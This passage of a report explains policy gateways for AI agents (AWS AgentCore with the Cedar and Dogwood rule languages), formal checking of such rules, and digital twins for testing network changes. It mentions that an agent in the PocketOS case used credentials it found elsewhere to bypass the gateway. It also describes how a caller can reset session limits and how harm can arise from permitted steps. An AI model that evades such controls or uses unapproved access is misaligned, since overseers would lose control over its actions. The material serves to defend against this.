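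Cloud providers are starting to distinguish agents from human users in their interfaces. In December 2026 AWS previewed identities for individual agents, according to KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026). A rule can then deny an agent an action that its engineer is allowed to take, which was not possible when AWS gave Kiro the same permissions as the engineers using it. AWS also previewed Greenlight, which keeps agents within limits that a company defines (Faisal, *AWS re:Invent*, 2026).

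### AgentCore Policy as a tool gateway

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is AWS's service for building and running agents, and its Policy feature checks their tool calls. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced the feature's release in thirteen regions on 3 March. A developer stores rules in a policy engine and attaches the engine to a gateway. When an agent calls a tool through the gateway, the engine evaluates the request against the rules, and the gateway allows or blocks it. These checks run outside the agent's code, so nothing in the model's prompt or output can switch them off.

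The rules are written in Cedar, AWS's open-source policy language, which denies requests by default and lets a single prohibition override any number of permissions. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* uses the example of a tool that pays refunds. Only a user named John is meant to process refunds, and only of "$500 or less". If John's agent requests a $200 refund, the permission matches and the gateway allows it. The same request for any other user matches no permission, so the gateway blocks it. The gateway also blocks John's refund of exactly $500, because the rule permits only amounts below 500. HashiCorp's documentation has a similar error in a rule that is meant to limit databases to 128 GB or less but rejects every size except 128 GB.

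A gateway's usefulness depends on how much a tool's inputs reveal about a change. If the shop's agent had a tool for opening ports, with the port and the address range as inputs, a Cedar rule could block edit (a). If its only tool applied a saved plan and took the file's name as input, the gateway could check only the file name, so the shop would still need a rule at the plan stage.

AWS promises only that the gateway intercepts every action that goes through it. An agent that finds a working credential elsewhere, as the PocketOS agent did, can bypass the gateway, so the agent should have no other network route to production and no credentials of its own.

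Teams can try out a rule on live traffic before enforcing it. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes a setting in which the engine evaluates the rule on every request, only logs the result, and counts how many decisions the rule would have changed. AWS concludes that if the count stays at zero, enforcing the rule will not block current traffic. This is a good test for unwanted refusals, but it provides no evidence that the rule would stop a dangerous request, since there may have been none during the trial.

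The engine as a whole also has a log-only setting. While it is on, the gateway doesn't block any requests, even those that break rules whose own status is "active". Anyone checking that the protection works has to look at both the engine's setting and the status of each rule.

The only documented decisions are allow and deny, so a team that wants some requests to wait for a person has to build that step itself. It might use the gateway's interceptors, which run custom code before or after a tool call, as HKU SPACE's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* explains. Rules can also depend on a classifier's score, for instance by blocking a message if the classifier is more than 70% confident that it contains violence. EconoTimes' *Check Point Integrates AI Security Checks With Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy* (2026) reports that customers can now add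 Check Point's checks for threats such as attacks hidden in prompts. These rules can catch problems that no fixed condition describes, but classifiers make mistakes, so the rules aren't as predictable as a test such as "amount below 500".

### How open-source projects use policy-as-code

In *An Empirical Study of Policy-as-Code Adoption in Open-Source Software Projects*, Foalem, Khomh and colleagues (2026) made the largest count of policy-as-code in public projects. They searched Google in March 2025, found 28 tools and kept nine that were open source and mainly for policy. They then searched GitHub for files typical of those tools and found 5,942 repositories. Removing projects with little following or no recent activity left 399 repositories with 12,152 policy files.

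OPA accounted for 62% of the files but appeared in only 29% of the repositories, so the projects that use it tend to have many rules. Kyverno, a policy tool for Kubernetes, came next with 16% of the files and 21% of the repositories. About 85% of the projects used a single tool. The most common pairing was OPA with Gatekeeper, which enforces OPA's rules in Kubernetes.

Foalem and colleagues sampled 373 files to find out what the rules were for. They used a language model to suggest a category for each file, and two researchers reviewed the labels. Security accounted for 65.4% and compliance with standards or company policy for 21.3%. Workflow automation, deployment control and cost made up the rest.

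These figures describe published rules, which may differ a lot from the ones companies run, since companies usually keep their own rules private. Documentation, tutorials and demonstrations made up 37% of the repositories, and only 17% were for infrastructure operations. The researchers also counted files, and the presence of a rule file in a repository does not show that any enforcement point uses it or that it has ever stopped a bad change.

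The emphasis on security is still informative, because security rules are often easy to check against a plan. For example, checking whether a port is open to every address only requires reading one field. None of the study's five main categories covers whether a system can still handle its load after a change, which is what the shop needs to know about edit (b).

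## How can errors in the rules be found?

A policy engine can apply a wrong rule perfectly. AWS's refund rule, for example, would wrongly refuse a refund of exactly $500 every time. Reading the rules and trying sample requests both help, but they miss cases that nobody thinks of. For rules written in some languages, including Cedar, the language of the refund rule, a program can also analyze every possible request at once.

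### How Cedar combines rules

A Cedar rule begins with `permit` or `forbid`, names the users, actions and resources it covers, and may add conditions. Cedar allows a request if at least one permit rule matches it and no forbid rule does, as Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), in *Cedar*, explain. For permit rules P₁ to Pₙ and forbid rules F₁ to Fₘ:

allowed(r) = (P₁(r) ∨ … ∨ Pₙ(r)) ∧ ¬(F₁(r) ∨ … ∨ Fₘ(r))

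Here *r* is the request, ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". If no permit rule matches, the first bracket is false and Cedar refuses the request. The order of the rules does not matter. Adding a permit rule can only expand the set of allowed requests, and adding a forbid rule can only shrink it.

When two conditions are in separate permit rules, a request has to satisfy only one of them. A team that wants both conditions to hold therefore has to put them in the same permit rule or write one of them as a prohibition.

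### Searching for a request that two policies decide differently

Each rule is a logical condition, so a program can translate a whole set of rules into one formula. An SMT solver looks for values that make a formula true, and it can handle numbers and text as well as true-or-false conditions. To compare an old policy with a new one, Cedar's tools use the solver to look for a request that one policy allows and the other doesn't. They report any such request it finds as a counterexample. If none exists, the two policies are equivalent.

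Take an invented team that lets an agent restart any server outside production:

```cedar
permit (principal, action == Action::"RestartServer", resource)
unless { resource.production };
```

An engineer later adds a condition, expecting the longer rule to be stricter:

```cedar
permit (principal, action == Action::"RestartServer", resource)
unless { resource.production && context.office_hours };
```

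Write *p* for "the server is in production" and *h* for "it is office hours". The old rule permits a restart when ¬p holds, and the new one when ¬(p ∧ h) holds. There are four kinds of request:

| Server | Time | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Office hours | Allow | Allow |
| Test | Night | Allow | Allow |
| Production | Office hours | Deny | Deny |
| Production | Night | Deny | **Allow** |

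The two formulas differ only when p ∧ ¬h holds, so the solver returns an example of that case, a production server at night. The engineer had added the condition to an exception, which widened the permission by narrowing the exception to it.

AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives a similar example involving bulk discounts. The old rule excluded limited-edition products. The new one excludes them only in orders of more than 200 units, so an order for 73 now gets the discount. Cedar's analysis labels the new version "More permissive". The analysis doesn't show whether the rule's author intended the change, so a person still has to review it.

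Rewriting rules can also remove access by mistake. In an example from Cutler and colleagues, one rule lets every user of a to-do application create lists and view their own, and another forbids interns to create lists. When someone merges the two rules into one, the solver finds an intern who could view his own lists under the old rules but can't under the new one.

A person could check four combinations by hand, but a rule about order quantities covers far too many requests to try one by one, so the solver reasons about whole ranges of values. In Cutler and colleagues' tests on example applications, translating and answering a question took 75.1 milliseconds on average. They designed the translation so that the solver can always reach an answer and the formula has a solution exactly when a real difference exists. This works because Cedar leaves out general loops and other features that would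 make exact analysis impossible.

The solver can also examine a single set of rules. AWS describes a rule that can never permit anything because it requires a customer to be both "Gold" and "Platinum". Another permits every order because it covers orders of at least 100 items and orders of fewer than 100. In a third example, one rule permits refunds under $100 for gold customers, but another forbids refunds under $500 for the same customers, so the permission has no effect. AgentCore runs such checks when a developer attaches rules to a gateway, and rejects the operation if it finds an error.

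### Checking the engine itself

Analysing the rules helps only if the engine follows the semantics that the analysis assumes. Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024), in *How We Built Cedar*, describe how the developers checked this. They wrote a compact model of Cedar in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. They then proved seven properties of the model:

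- A matching forbid rule always leads to a denial.
- Cedar denies a request that no permit rule matches.
- Every allowed request has a permit rule that matched it.
- The order of the rules, and any duplicates, don't affect the decision.
- Cedar's shortcut of evaluating only the relevant rules gives the same decision as evaluating all of them.
- A rule that passes Cedar's validator never causes a type error.
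- Every function in the model terminates.

These proofs apply to the model, which has 1,673 lines, and not to the 15,693 lines of Rust code that run in production. To check that the two agree, the developers generate millions of random policies, data sets and requests, run them through both and compare the answers. Purely random policies would mostly refer to things that don't exist, so one generator first creates a consistent set of types and then writes policies and requests to fit it. The tests run daily, for six hours on each target.

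Attempting the proofs exposed four bugs in the validator, one of which could have made it run forever. Random testing found 21 more in various components, including one in an outside package for reading IP addresses. The proofs alone would have missed that bug because the model did not include the package. The evidence for the translator that feeds the solver is weaker. Cutler and colleagues list a verified translator among their contributions, but Disselkoen and colleagues reported in the same year that they were still working on its Lean model.

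Cutler and colleagues also found that, on three example applications with random inputs, Cedar was 42.8 to 80.8 times as fast as Rego and 28.7 to 35.2 times as fast as OpenFGA, a language for permissions that depend on relationships between users and objects. Most of these researchers worked at AWS, which makes Cedar, and they tested application permissions, not Terraform plans. In a later comparison by other researchers, OPA averaged 1.89 milliseconds per request and Cedar 8.56, but the two engines ran in different setups and the researchers did not treat it as a controlled speed test. The difference in speed could matter to a gateway that checks every tool call, but it hardly matters for a Terraform change that takes minutes to apply.

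### A faulty prohibition stops prohibiting

A Cedar rule can fail during evaluation, for instance because it refers to an attribute that the resource doesn't have. Disselkoen and colleagues explain that Cedar then ignores the rule and decides from the others. For a permit rule this is safe, because Cedar has one reason fewer to allow the request. But a forbid rule that fails no longer forbids anything. Consider these two rules:

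```cedar
permit (principal, action == Action::"DeleteVolume", resource);

forbid (principal, action == Action::"DeleteVolume", resource)
when { resource.protectd };
```

Suppose an agent asks to delete a storage volume whose `protected` attribute is true. The permit rule matches, but the forbid rule refers to `protectd`, a misspelling, so it fails with an error and Cedar allows the deletion. An engine could instead refuse any request that causes a rule to fail, but then one misspelling in a broad rule could stop all work.

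Cedar's validator catches the misspelling before the rule goes into use. The team supplies a schema, which lists the types of users and resources, their attributes, and the actions that apply to them. The validator checks each rule against every kind of request that the schema allows. It also rejects a rule that reads an optional attribute without first checking that it exists. Accepted rules cause no type errors as long as real requests match the schema. A few other errors are still possible, such as a sum that is too large for Cedar's integers.

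The existence test can introduce a mistake. Suppose `protected` is optional, and the team corrects the condition to `when { resource has protected && resource.protected }`. The rule then doesn't protect volumes that nobody has labelled. A prohibition that applies `unless { resource has disposable && resource.disposable }` would cover them. The validator accepts both versions, so the team has to decide what should happen to a volume without a label.

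### Rules that language models draft

Many organisations have their rules only in prose, and a language model can translate them into code. *ARPACCINO* (Romeo, Arena and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that turns written policies into Rego. The agent looks up documentation, drafts a rule and runs OPA's syntax checker. The checker can't detect whether a rule has the wrong meaning, so an outside expert accepts or rejects it. The agent then applies the accepted rule to a Terraform plan and edits the infrastructure files until they comply.

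The researchers tested five written policies of increasing difficulty on one Terraform setup. They ran three models alone, then with documentation, and then in the full system. The number of correct rules out of five was:

| Model | Alone | With documentation | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Every failure without the full system was a syntax error, and the checker's feedback let the two weaker models correct nearly all of them. Claude Sonnet 4 didn't need this help, and newer models probably don't either. Writing a rule was easier than fixing the infrastructure, where GPT-4o modified only one of the three Terraform files that needed changes. But five policies are too few to estimate an error rate, because a model that got only 55% of such rules right would still have about a 5% chance of a perfect score.

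In one published example, a test missed an error in a generated rule. The written policy allowed only virtual machines with four cores. The rule checks only the machines in the plan's top-level module, but Terraform lists machines from nested modules separately, so an eight-core machine in a nested module would pass. The test setup contained a single machine, in the top-level module, so the rule gave the right answer.

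AWS's tool for drafting Cedar rules adds automatic checks. It generates a schema from the descriptions of the agent's tools and rejects drafts that refer to tools or inputs that don't exist. The solver then checks for rules that allow everything, allow nothing or contain impossible conditions, and the model uses the results to correct its draft. AWS reports a significant improvement in accuracy but gives no figure.

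None of these checks can establish that a rule matches its author's intention, because the solver compares one formula with another and the intention exists only in prose or in someone's head. The faulty refund rule would pass every check because its names are valid, some requests satisfy it and others don't, and it contradicts nothing. AWS acknowledges this limit in *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, where it tells users to compare each generated rule with the sentence it came from.

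The sentence a rule is based on may be ambiguous. For example, "no more than three transfers per hour" leaves unclear whether the limit applies to each caller or each account, and whether failed attempts count. A model drafting the rule has to choose an interpretation, which may be plausible but wrong. To help catch such errors, the sentence's author can state the expected answer for a few borderline requests, such as a refund of exactly $500, before seeing the draft. A team could also ask for two independent drafts and use the solver to list the requests on which they differ, though drafts that agree may still share the same misreading.

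### Harm built from permitted steps

Cedar evaluates each request separately, so even a correct rule can't detect harm that arises only from a series of requests. AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action*, which announced new AgentCore controls in August 2026, gives several examples. An agent looks up one customer's account and then transfers money to a different account number. Another places many orders, each below the approval threshold, that together exceed the budget. A third retries a failing tool all night, running up token costs.

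Infrastructure has the same problem. A rule might let an agent remove one server at a time from a group of ten because nine can carry the load, but ten permitted removals would leave no servers. An agent might also switch off a database's deletion protection in one change and delete the database in the next.

Purpose is harder to capture in a rule than sequence. An agent may send identical requests whether it is reading customer records to answer a support ticket or to compile a marketing list. A policy can require the agent to state its purpose, but the engine checks only the statement. AWS advises against turning a sentence such as "act in the customer's best financial interest" into a rule, because it names no action or field to check.

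### Rules over an agent's history

The August release included Dogwood, an open-source language that extends Cedar with conditions on what an agent has already done. Every valid Cedar rule is also a valid Dogwood rule. AWS's *Temporal policies* describes four main operations, which check whether an event occurred within a period, check whether a condition has held since some event, count events, and add up their values.

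An infrastructure team might use the first operation to require a backup before a deletion:

```
permit (principal, action == AgentCore::Action::"DeleteVolume", resource)
when temporal {
    formerly within 1h AgentCore::Action::"BackUpVolume"::response{
        eventResource: resource,
        input.volume: context.input.volume
    }
};
```

`response` means a call that returned successfully. If the agent backs up volume A and asks to delete it half an hour later, the engine allows the deletion. The engine blocks a request to delete volume B because the volume names don't match, and it blocks the deletion of volume A if the backup failed or happened two hours earlier. The rule doesn't check whether the backup can be restored.

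It is easy to make the wrong choice about whether a rule should add up requests or responses. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes an AWS example with a $5,000 cap and three simultaneous transfers of $2,000 each. A rule that adds up responses allows all three, because none has completed when the rule is checked. If the rule adds up requests instead, it blocks the third transfer, which would bring the total to $6,000.

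Other rules need responses. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* has a rule that limits each approval to one transfer by permitting a transfer only if none has completed since the last approval. This works when transfers run one after another, but an agent that sent a second transfer before the first finished could apparently use the same approval twice.

Even published rules can contain errors that are hard to spot. AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) presents seven rules for a bank's trading agent. In the copy on HKU SPACE's site, one rule should stop the agent from trading after 15 minutes without contact from a human adviser, but it does the reverse, permitting trades unless such contact occurred in the last 15 minutes. Several other requirements are written as separate permit rules for the same action, so a trade needs to meet only one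 of them. One of these rules permits any trade below $25,000, so the agent could make small trades without the required price check, even after exhausting its $60,000 budget. Testing the full set of rules against the post's tables of expected decisions would probably have exposed both mistakes.

### What the history costs

A history rule needs a reliable record of events, so the engine has to store events, order them correctly and keep each customer's history separate. InfoQ reports that evaluation time can grow with the length of the log. To limit the load, AgentCore allows at most 25 history rules per policy engine, three history operations per rule and a 24-hour window.

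The history also covers only one session, and the caller supplies the session's ID, so the caller can reset every count and total by starting a new session. AWS promises in its announcement that the limits hold however an agent behaves, but warns in its documentation that a session limit is not "a security control against a determined caller". The limit is much stronger if separate software assigns the ID and the agent can't change it. Adding or updating a history rule also ends the active sessions, which erases their totals. AgentCore's separate rate limits apply to each user across the gateway, but they cover requests, tokens and open connections per second or minute, not money spent over a day.

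For finding errors, Dogwood's main drawback is that Cedar's solver-based tools can't analyse its history conditions. The tools therefore can't find a sequence of events for which the old and new versions of a policy give different decisions. According to InfoQ, this is why AWS made Dogwood a separate language instead of extending Cedar.

Research systems make other trade-offs. *Agentproof* (2026) compiles history rules into finite automata, which store only their current state, one of a fixed number. Checking each new event takes the same small amount of work however long the history is, but an automaton can't hold an unlimited running total. *Sapien* (2026) describes whole sequences of allowed tool calls and permits a call only if the sequence so far could still become one of them. This catches unforeseen combinations, but someone has to describe every legitimate way of doing the task. The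 rules in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) can follow dependencies between events across several agents, but the language has no built-in notion of time, so rate limits require manual work with timestamps. *LEANGUARD* (2026) recovers some of the lost assurance. Its rules can refer to earlier events, and Lean checks the proofs once, when a team builds the policy, so individual calls need no new proof.

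### Asking for evidence of earlier steps

Another approach is to leave the history out of the rule and require documents showing that earlier steps took place. In *VeriWeave Govern*, Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya (2026) built an engine that works this way. A rule can require particular types of evidence, such as an approved change ticket and a rollback plan, and no number of other documents makes up for a missing ticket. The engine denies a request if any matching rule denies it. Otherwise, it sends the request to a person if a rule requires review, if evidence is missing or if no rule matches. It allows all other requests. In the paper's example, a production deployment goes to a person even when the evidence is complete.

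On 60,000 synthetic cases, the engine gave the expected answer 98.9% of the time and never allowed a request that it should have stopped. Without the evidence requirement, it wrongly allowed 28.7% of the cases. But the expected answers came from the same logic that the engine implements, so these results mainly confirm that the engine follows its own design.

A smaller test is more informative about the rules. Two people independently judged 150 invented cases that drew on EU and Austrian law, and they agreed on every one. Three policy engines, VeriWeave, OPA and Cedar, each applied a version of the same policy and matched the people on 80% of the cases. Each engine's 30 disagreements were requests that the people would have allowed but the engine sent for review. All three made the same number and kind of errors, which suggests that they applied the policy correctly and that the policy was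 too cautious. A language model, Gemma 4 31B, matched the people on 97% of the cases and also allowed nothing that they would have stopped. A test of 150 cases can't rule out rare but dangerous approvals, so it doesn't show that the model could safely replace fixed rules, but the model's answers could help a team find rules that are stricter than people want.

Mohsenzadegan and colleagues also propose running a fixed set of cases through each new version of the rules before it goes live, and listing every case it newly allows, denies or sends for review. Unlike a solver, this method can miss a difference that none of the cases triggers. But it needs no formal analysis, so a team could also use it to test history rules on recorded sequences of tool calls.

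## How does a digital twin show what a change would do?

The operators could not tell from the shop's rules whether edit (b), the lower connection limit, is safe. They can find out by trying the edit on a digital twin that receives the shop's real traffic.

### The steps of a twin test

Testing a change on a twin takes four steps:

1. **Snapshot.** Record the live system's configuration and state at one moment.
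2. **Change.** Apply the proposed change to a copy of that snapshot. Production stays as it was.
3. **Run.** Compute how the changed copy would behave, or start it up and watch.
4. **Compare.** Check the result against stated requirements, and against how the system behaved before the change.

The two comparisons in the last step catch different mistakes. Requirements, such as "customers can reach the checkout page", cover only what somebody thought to write down. A comparison with the earlier behaviour covers everything the twin models, but it also lists the intended differences. A change passes when the changed copy meets every requirement and every difference between its behaviour and the snapshot's is intended.

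Running the same test on S also shows whether the change caused a failure. If the checkout page fails both with and without the change, either the fault was already there or something is wrong with the twin.

### Replaying the shop's traffic

Suppose the shop's twin is a second server with the same version of PostgreSQL, a recent copy of the data and a recording of the requests from the shop's busiest period. The operators disconnect the twin from the payment and email services, because a repeated order could otherwise charge a real customer. They then replay the recording, which means sending the requests again with their original timing.

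With production's limit of 500, the replay uses up to 420 connections at once, and the database accepts them all. The operators then set the limit to 300 and replay the recording. The connections run out as traffic approaches its peak, and PostgreSQL rejects further attempts with an error. The shop requires the database to accept every connection at peak traffic, so edit (b) fails. The agent can drop the edit or propose a limit that leaves some room for growth above 420.

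The shop could have compared 420 with 300 without a twin if its monitoring had already recorded the 420. But the number of connections a shop needs isn't fixed. On average, it equals the request rate multiplied by how long each request holds a connection. For example, 2,100 requests a second that each take 0.2 seconds need 2,100 × 0.2 = 420 connections. With only 300, the database could serve 300 ÷ 0.2 = 1,500 requests a second. If the shop's software made the remaining requests wait, the queue would grow by 600 every second and reach 36,000 after a one-minute peak.

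That calculation assumes each request still takes 0.2 seconds. Databases sometimes work faster when fewer connections compete for the processor and disk. If each request took 0.14 seconds, 294 connections would be enough. The replay tests this because it runs the real database software under the new limit. In the shop's case, the database still refuses connections, so any speed-up is too small to help.

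### Four kinds of twin

The shop's twin runs real software, but many twins only calculate what the software would do. Auge and colleagues, whose paper on Aether describes a twin for computer networks, compare four kinds by fidelity and scale:

| Kind | How it works | Fidelity | Scale | Cost and main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical model | Computes behaviour from configuration files | Low to medium | High | Cheap to run, but leaves out traffic load |
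| Simulation | Imitates traffic, delays and losses | Medium | Medium | Costs more, and needs the network's layout from another tool |
| Emulation | Runs the devices' real software on virtual machines | High | Low | Needs a lot of computing power, and leaves out special hardware |
| Physical copy | Uses the same equipment as production | Highest | Lowest | Usually too expensive for more than a small part of the system |

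These ratings are averages, and fidelity depends on the question. A logical model can determine exactly whether a firewall's rules admit a certain packet. Even an exact physical copy of the shop's database would reveal nothing about edit (b) without realistic traffic.

The scale column is also relative, and "low" seems to reflect how much hardware each emulated device needs more than a hard limit on network size. *Lessons from the evolution of the Batfish configuration analysis tool* (Brown, Fogel and colleagues, 2023) reports that a logical model can analyse a network of 2,735 devices in five minutes on a laptop. Emulation has handled even more devices, though with far more hardware. Slides from a 2019 talk at the North American Network Operators' Group (NANOG) describe an emulated copy of a production network with about 5,000 routers.

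Networks are a good place to study digital twins because engineers have been building twins of networks for over a decade. A network's behaviour is also easier to copy than, say, that of a shop's customers, because it follows largely from the network's configuration files.

### Batfish: computing routes from configuration files

Routers pass each packet of data from one to the next until it reaches its destination. Each router has a forwarding table, which lists where to send packets for each range of addresses. Routers usually build these tables themselves, using configuration files that engineers write and messages they exchange with neighbouring routers, so a small edit to one router's configuration can redirect traffic on many others.

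Before Batfish, engineers had two main ways to look for errors in network configurations. Some tools searched configuration files for known mistakes but couldn't work out where packets would go. Others analysed the forwarding tables of live routers, which was more accurate but found an error only after it had reached production. *A General Approach to Network Configuration Analysis*, by Fogel, Fung and colleagues, introduced Batfish in 2015 as a tool that computes the forwarding tables from the configuration files before anyone applies them.

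Batfish first translates the configuration files, which differ between manufacturers, into a common format. The user also supplies an environment, meaning which links are working and which routes neighbouring networks are announcing. Batfish then applies the routing rules repeatedly until the routes stop changing. Finally, it uses the resulting forwarding tables to search for packets that would break a requirement, and returns an example if it finds one. Because the environment is an input, an engineer can also check what would happen if a particular link failed.

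Fogel and colleagues ran Batfish on two large university networks and found many errors, most of which the operators confirmed. One of Batfish's standard checks looks for packets that reach their destination along one path but are lost along another. Such faults are hard to notice because a user who retries a failed connection often gets the working path.

The original version of Batfish took hours on large networks. By 2023, its developers had rewritten most of it, and on one test network it computed the forwarding tables 1,500 times as fast. The speedup made it practical to run Batfish on every proposed change. Brown and colleagues describe an engineer who planned to change how a network connected to its internet provider and expected to edit two devices. Repeated tests in Batfish showed that the change required edits to ten. This is a single anecdote from the tool's developers, but it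 shows an error that a colleague reading the two edited files would probably have missed.

### CrystalNet: running the routers' own software

Batfish applies rules for how routers interpret their configuration but doesn't run the routers' software, which Microsoft also wanted to test. *CrystalNet* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2017) lists the triggers of large outages on a cloud network as device failures, buggy device software, configuration errors, unproven management tools and human error. A logical model like Batfish is well suited to finding configuration errors, but it can't reproduce bugs in the device software.

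According to Microsoft, its researchers had spent two years studying outages at the major cloud providers and believed that testing on an identical copy of the network would reveal most problems in advance. Copying all the hardware would have cost too much, so they built CrystalNet, which runs the manufacturers' software on virtual machines and connects them in the same layout as the real network. Engineers can log in to the emulated routers as they would to real ones, and can also connect real devices. CrystalNet reduces the cost by calculating how much of the network it must emulate for that part to behave like the original.

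Microsoft used the CrystalNet emulator to prepare a redesign of its regional networks, which had to keep carrying customers' traffic throughout. The engineers rehearsed the migration on the emulator and found several bugs in their scripts. The migration caused no incidents, not even from typing mistakes, and the engineers credited the practice sessions. Microsoft had no comparable migration without the emulator, so it's hard to know how much CrystalNet contributed to that success. The bugs are stronger evidence that it helped, since the engineers would otherwise have run those scripts on the live network.

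The NANOG slides describe how engineers used a Microsoft emulator when migrating more than 30 regions. Without an emulator, engineers tested a procedure on a few devices in a lab, applied it in production, and rolled back if it failed. On an emulated copy, they could run the whole procedure step by step, reset it to try another idea, or use it to train colleagues.

### Comparing the network before and after

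A twin can show that a change does what its author wanted and still miss damage the change does elsewhere. Batfish's *Introduction to Forwarding Change Validation* describes a small network with two core routers, where all traffic normally goes through the first. Engineers want to take the first router out of service for maintenance, so they raise the cost of its links from 1 to 500. Routers choose the path with the lowest total cost, so this should send all traffic through the second.

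Batfish searches the changed copy for packets from outside that still pass through the first router and finds none, so the change has worked as intended. Batfish then compares the two snapshots for packets that arrived before the change but don't arrive after it, and finds that the web server has become unreachable. The second router has a leftover route that discards packets for the server, and nobody had noticed because no traffic used that router. After the engineers remove the route, both checks pass.

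In a network this small, somebody could simply list every server that must stay reachable. Xu, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Relational Network Verification*, studied a cloud provider's global network with over a thousand routers and about a million classes of traffic, where such a list is impractical. They describe one change that was meant to stop traffic between regions A and D from passing through region B. It took the engineers four attempts over three weeks:

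- **First attempt.** Nothing moved, because routers in region B had a setting that overrode the shorter path.
- **Second attempt.** The traffic moved, but a typing mistake also diverted other traffic.
- **Third attempt.** With the mistake fixed, the engineers saw that the traffic was still passing through one group of routers in region B. It had done so on the second attempt too, but the other differences had hidden it.
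- **Fourth attempt.** The change worked.

The engineers already had a simulator that computed every path before and after a change. The slow part was checking the list of differences, which could have more than 10,000 entries. An experienced engineer can check only tens of entries a day. At 50 a day, 10,000 entries would take 200 working days. Engineers sometimes check only a sample, which can miss an important entry.

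Xu and colleagues' tool, Rela, checks the whole list automatically. The engineer describes the intended change as a relation R, which turns each old path into the path that should replace it. Rela then checks whether

old ▷ R = new

where "old" and "new" are the sets of paths in the two snapshots, and ▷ means applying the relation. For the change above, R replaces the path through region B with one that stays in region A until it reaches D, and keeps every other path as it was. "Keep everything else" takes a line or two however large the network is. The whole description was about ten lines long, although the change moved more than 100,000 flows of traffic. The equation would have failed for each of the first three attempts, and Rela would have listed the offending paths.

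Of the complex, high-risk changes made to the same network over seven months, 93% needed fewer than ten terms in Rela's language, and Rela finished checking 80% within 20 minutes. Xu and colleagues didn't measure how many outages Rela would have prevented. Rela represents a network only as a set of paths, so it can't describe changes to the packets themselves. *Network Change Validation with Relational NetKAT* (Xu, Kincaid and colleagues, 2026) adds this ability, so engineers can check changes to encrypted tunnels or to devices that rewrite addresses. Its prototype is considerably slower than Rela.

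### Aether: letting agents run the tests

Someone still has to decide which tests a change needs and write them in a language the tools accept. Aether, the system from Cisco and Swisscom, gives this work to agents.

The twin stores the network as a graph, a database of items and the connections between them. The bottom layer contains the devices, and higher layers hold their interfaces, routes, traffic filters and performance measurements. Aether updates the graph regularly with data from the live network. To save computing power, it builds a layer only when a test needs it.

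Five agents share the work, all using OpenAI's GPT-4o. An assistant agent talks to the user and hands out tasks, and a query agent turns questions in English into database queries on the graph. The other three handle a change in stages:

1. The impact agent reads the description of the change and works out which devices and services it could affect.
2. The planning agent writes a list of tests for this particular change.
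3. A person or a separate program, not Aether, writes the new configuration.
4. The execution agent runs the tests on a copy of the network with that configuration and reports the results.
5. If a test fails, the author revises the change and the tests run again. If they all pass, a person decides whether to deploy it.

The agents choose the tests, but other tools compute most of the results. Batfish checks for unreachable destinations, routing loops and faulty filters. A traffic simulator estimates delays and lost packets, and a neural network called RouteNet can make the same estimates faster. Another tool looks for unusual settings. This division protects against some mistakes, since a language model can't make Batfish report a route that isn't in the tables. But the agent can still give Batfish the wrong query. Bilal and colleagues similarly note that evidence that a network verifier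 works doesn't show that an agent has used it successfully.

#### What happens when production changes during a test

Aether versions its snapshots like source code, with production as the main branch and a separate branch for each proposed change. It also computes a short fingerprint of every layer on every device, which makes changes easy to see.

Suppose the twin is testing a new traffic filter when another team changes production. If the change was to an unrelated layer, the test result still holds. If it was to the same filters, Aether has to apply the proposed filter to the network's new state and test it again. Aether also repeats tests on layers that depend on the changed layer, because a filter can block the messages that routers use to learn routes.

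#### Tracing a route summary that loses traffic

One of Aether's tests recreates an incident at a major internet provider. Routers often combine many routes into a single summary to keep their tables short. For example, a router that can reach 10.1.1, 10.1.2 and other ranges might announce only that it can reach everything beginning with 10.1. (The incident involved IPv6 addresses, which are longer.) The provider was moving such a summary from one router to another.

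The new router announced the same summary route as the old one but lacked some of the detailed routes that the summary covered. The core routers had two equally good routes to 10.1 and split the traffic between them. The old router delivered the packets it received for 10.1.1, but the new router had no onward route for them and dropped them, so half of the flows failed.

The faulty configuration would have had a 50% chance of passing a basic test that sends one flow of packets. Aether's planning agent wrote more specific tests based on the purpose of the change. These checked that the routers announced the right summary and that the detailed routes did not appear where the summary should have replaced them. The experts' list of necessary checks also included whether unrelated traffic still arrived. Aether rejected the faulty configuration in every run.

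This kind of checking seems possible in some cases without understanding what a change is for, though Auge and colleagues argue that it is not. Ten random test flows would have less than a 0.1% chance of all missing the fault. Batfish's standard check for packets that arrive on one path and disappear on another should also find it, provided that Batfish's model covers the features involved. Knowing the purpose matters more for errors that lose no packets, such as detailed routes that stay visible when the change was meant to hide them.

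#### How well Aether detected faulty changes

The main test had eight scenarios, including a firewall update, a router taken out for maintenance and a move to a new internet link. A network expert, with help from generative AI, wrote the inputs and the correct answers. Each scenario had one good and one faulty version of the change. A language model reworded each request in three ways, giving four wordings with the original, and the agents ran ten times on every combination. The full design has 640 runs (8 × 2 × 4 × 10) but only 16 different changes.

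The engineers then used a laboratory copy with 25 routers and over 30,000 lines of configuration to test two real incidents from the provider. One was the lost traffic described above, and the other was a loop in which two parts of the network kept passing routes back and forth.

| Measure | Eight scenarios | Routing loop | Lost traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty changes blocked | 94% | 100% | 100% |
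| Precision | 64% | 57% | 90% |
| Experts' checks covered | not reported | 91.7% | 95.6% |
| Time per run | 223 seconds | 414 seconds | 395 seconds |

The 100% detection, 92–96% coverage and six-to-seven-minute time highlighted in the paper's summary all come from the two incidents. In the larger test, Aether missed 40% of the faulty changes in the maintenance scenario, where the fault was in a backup path. This is the same type of error as the leftover route in Batfish's tutorial.

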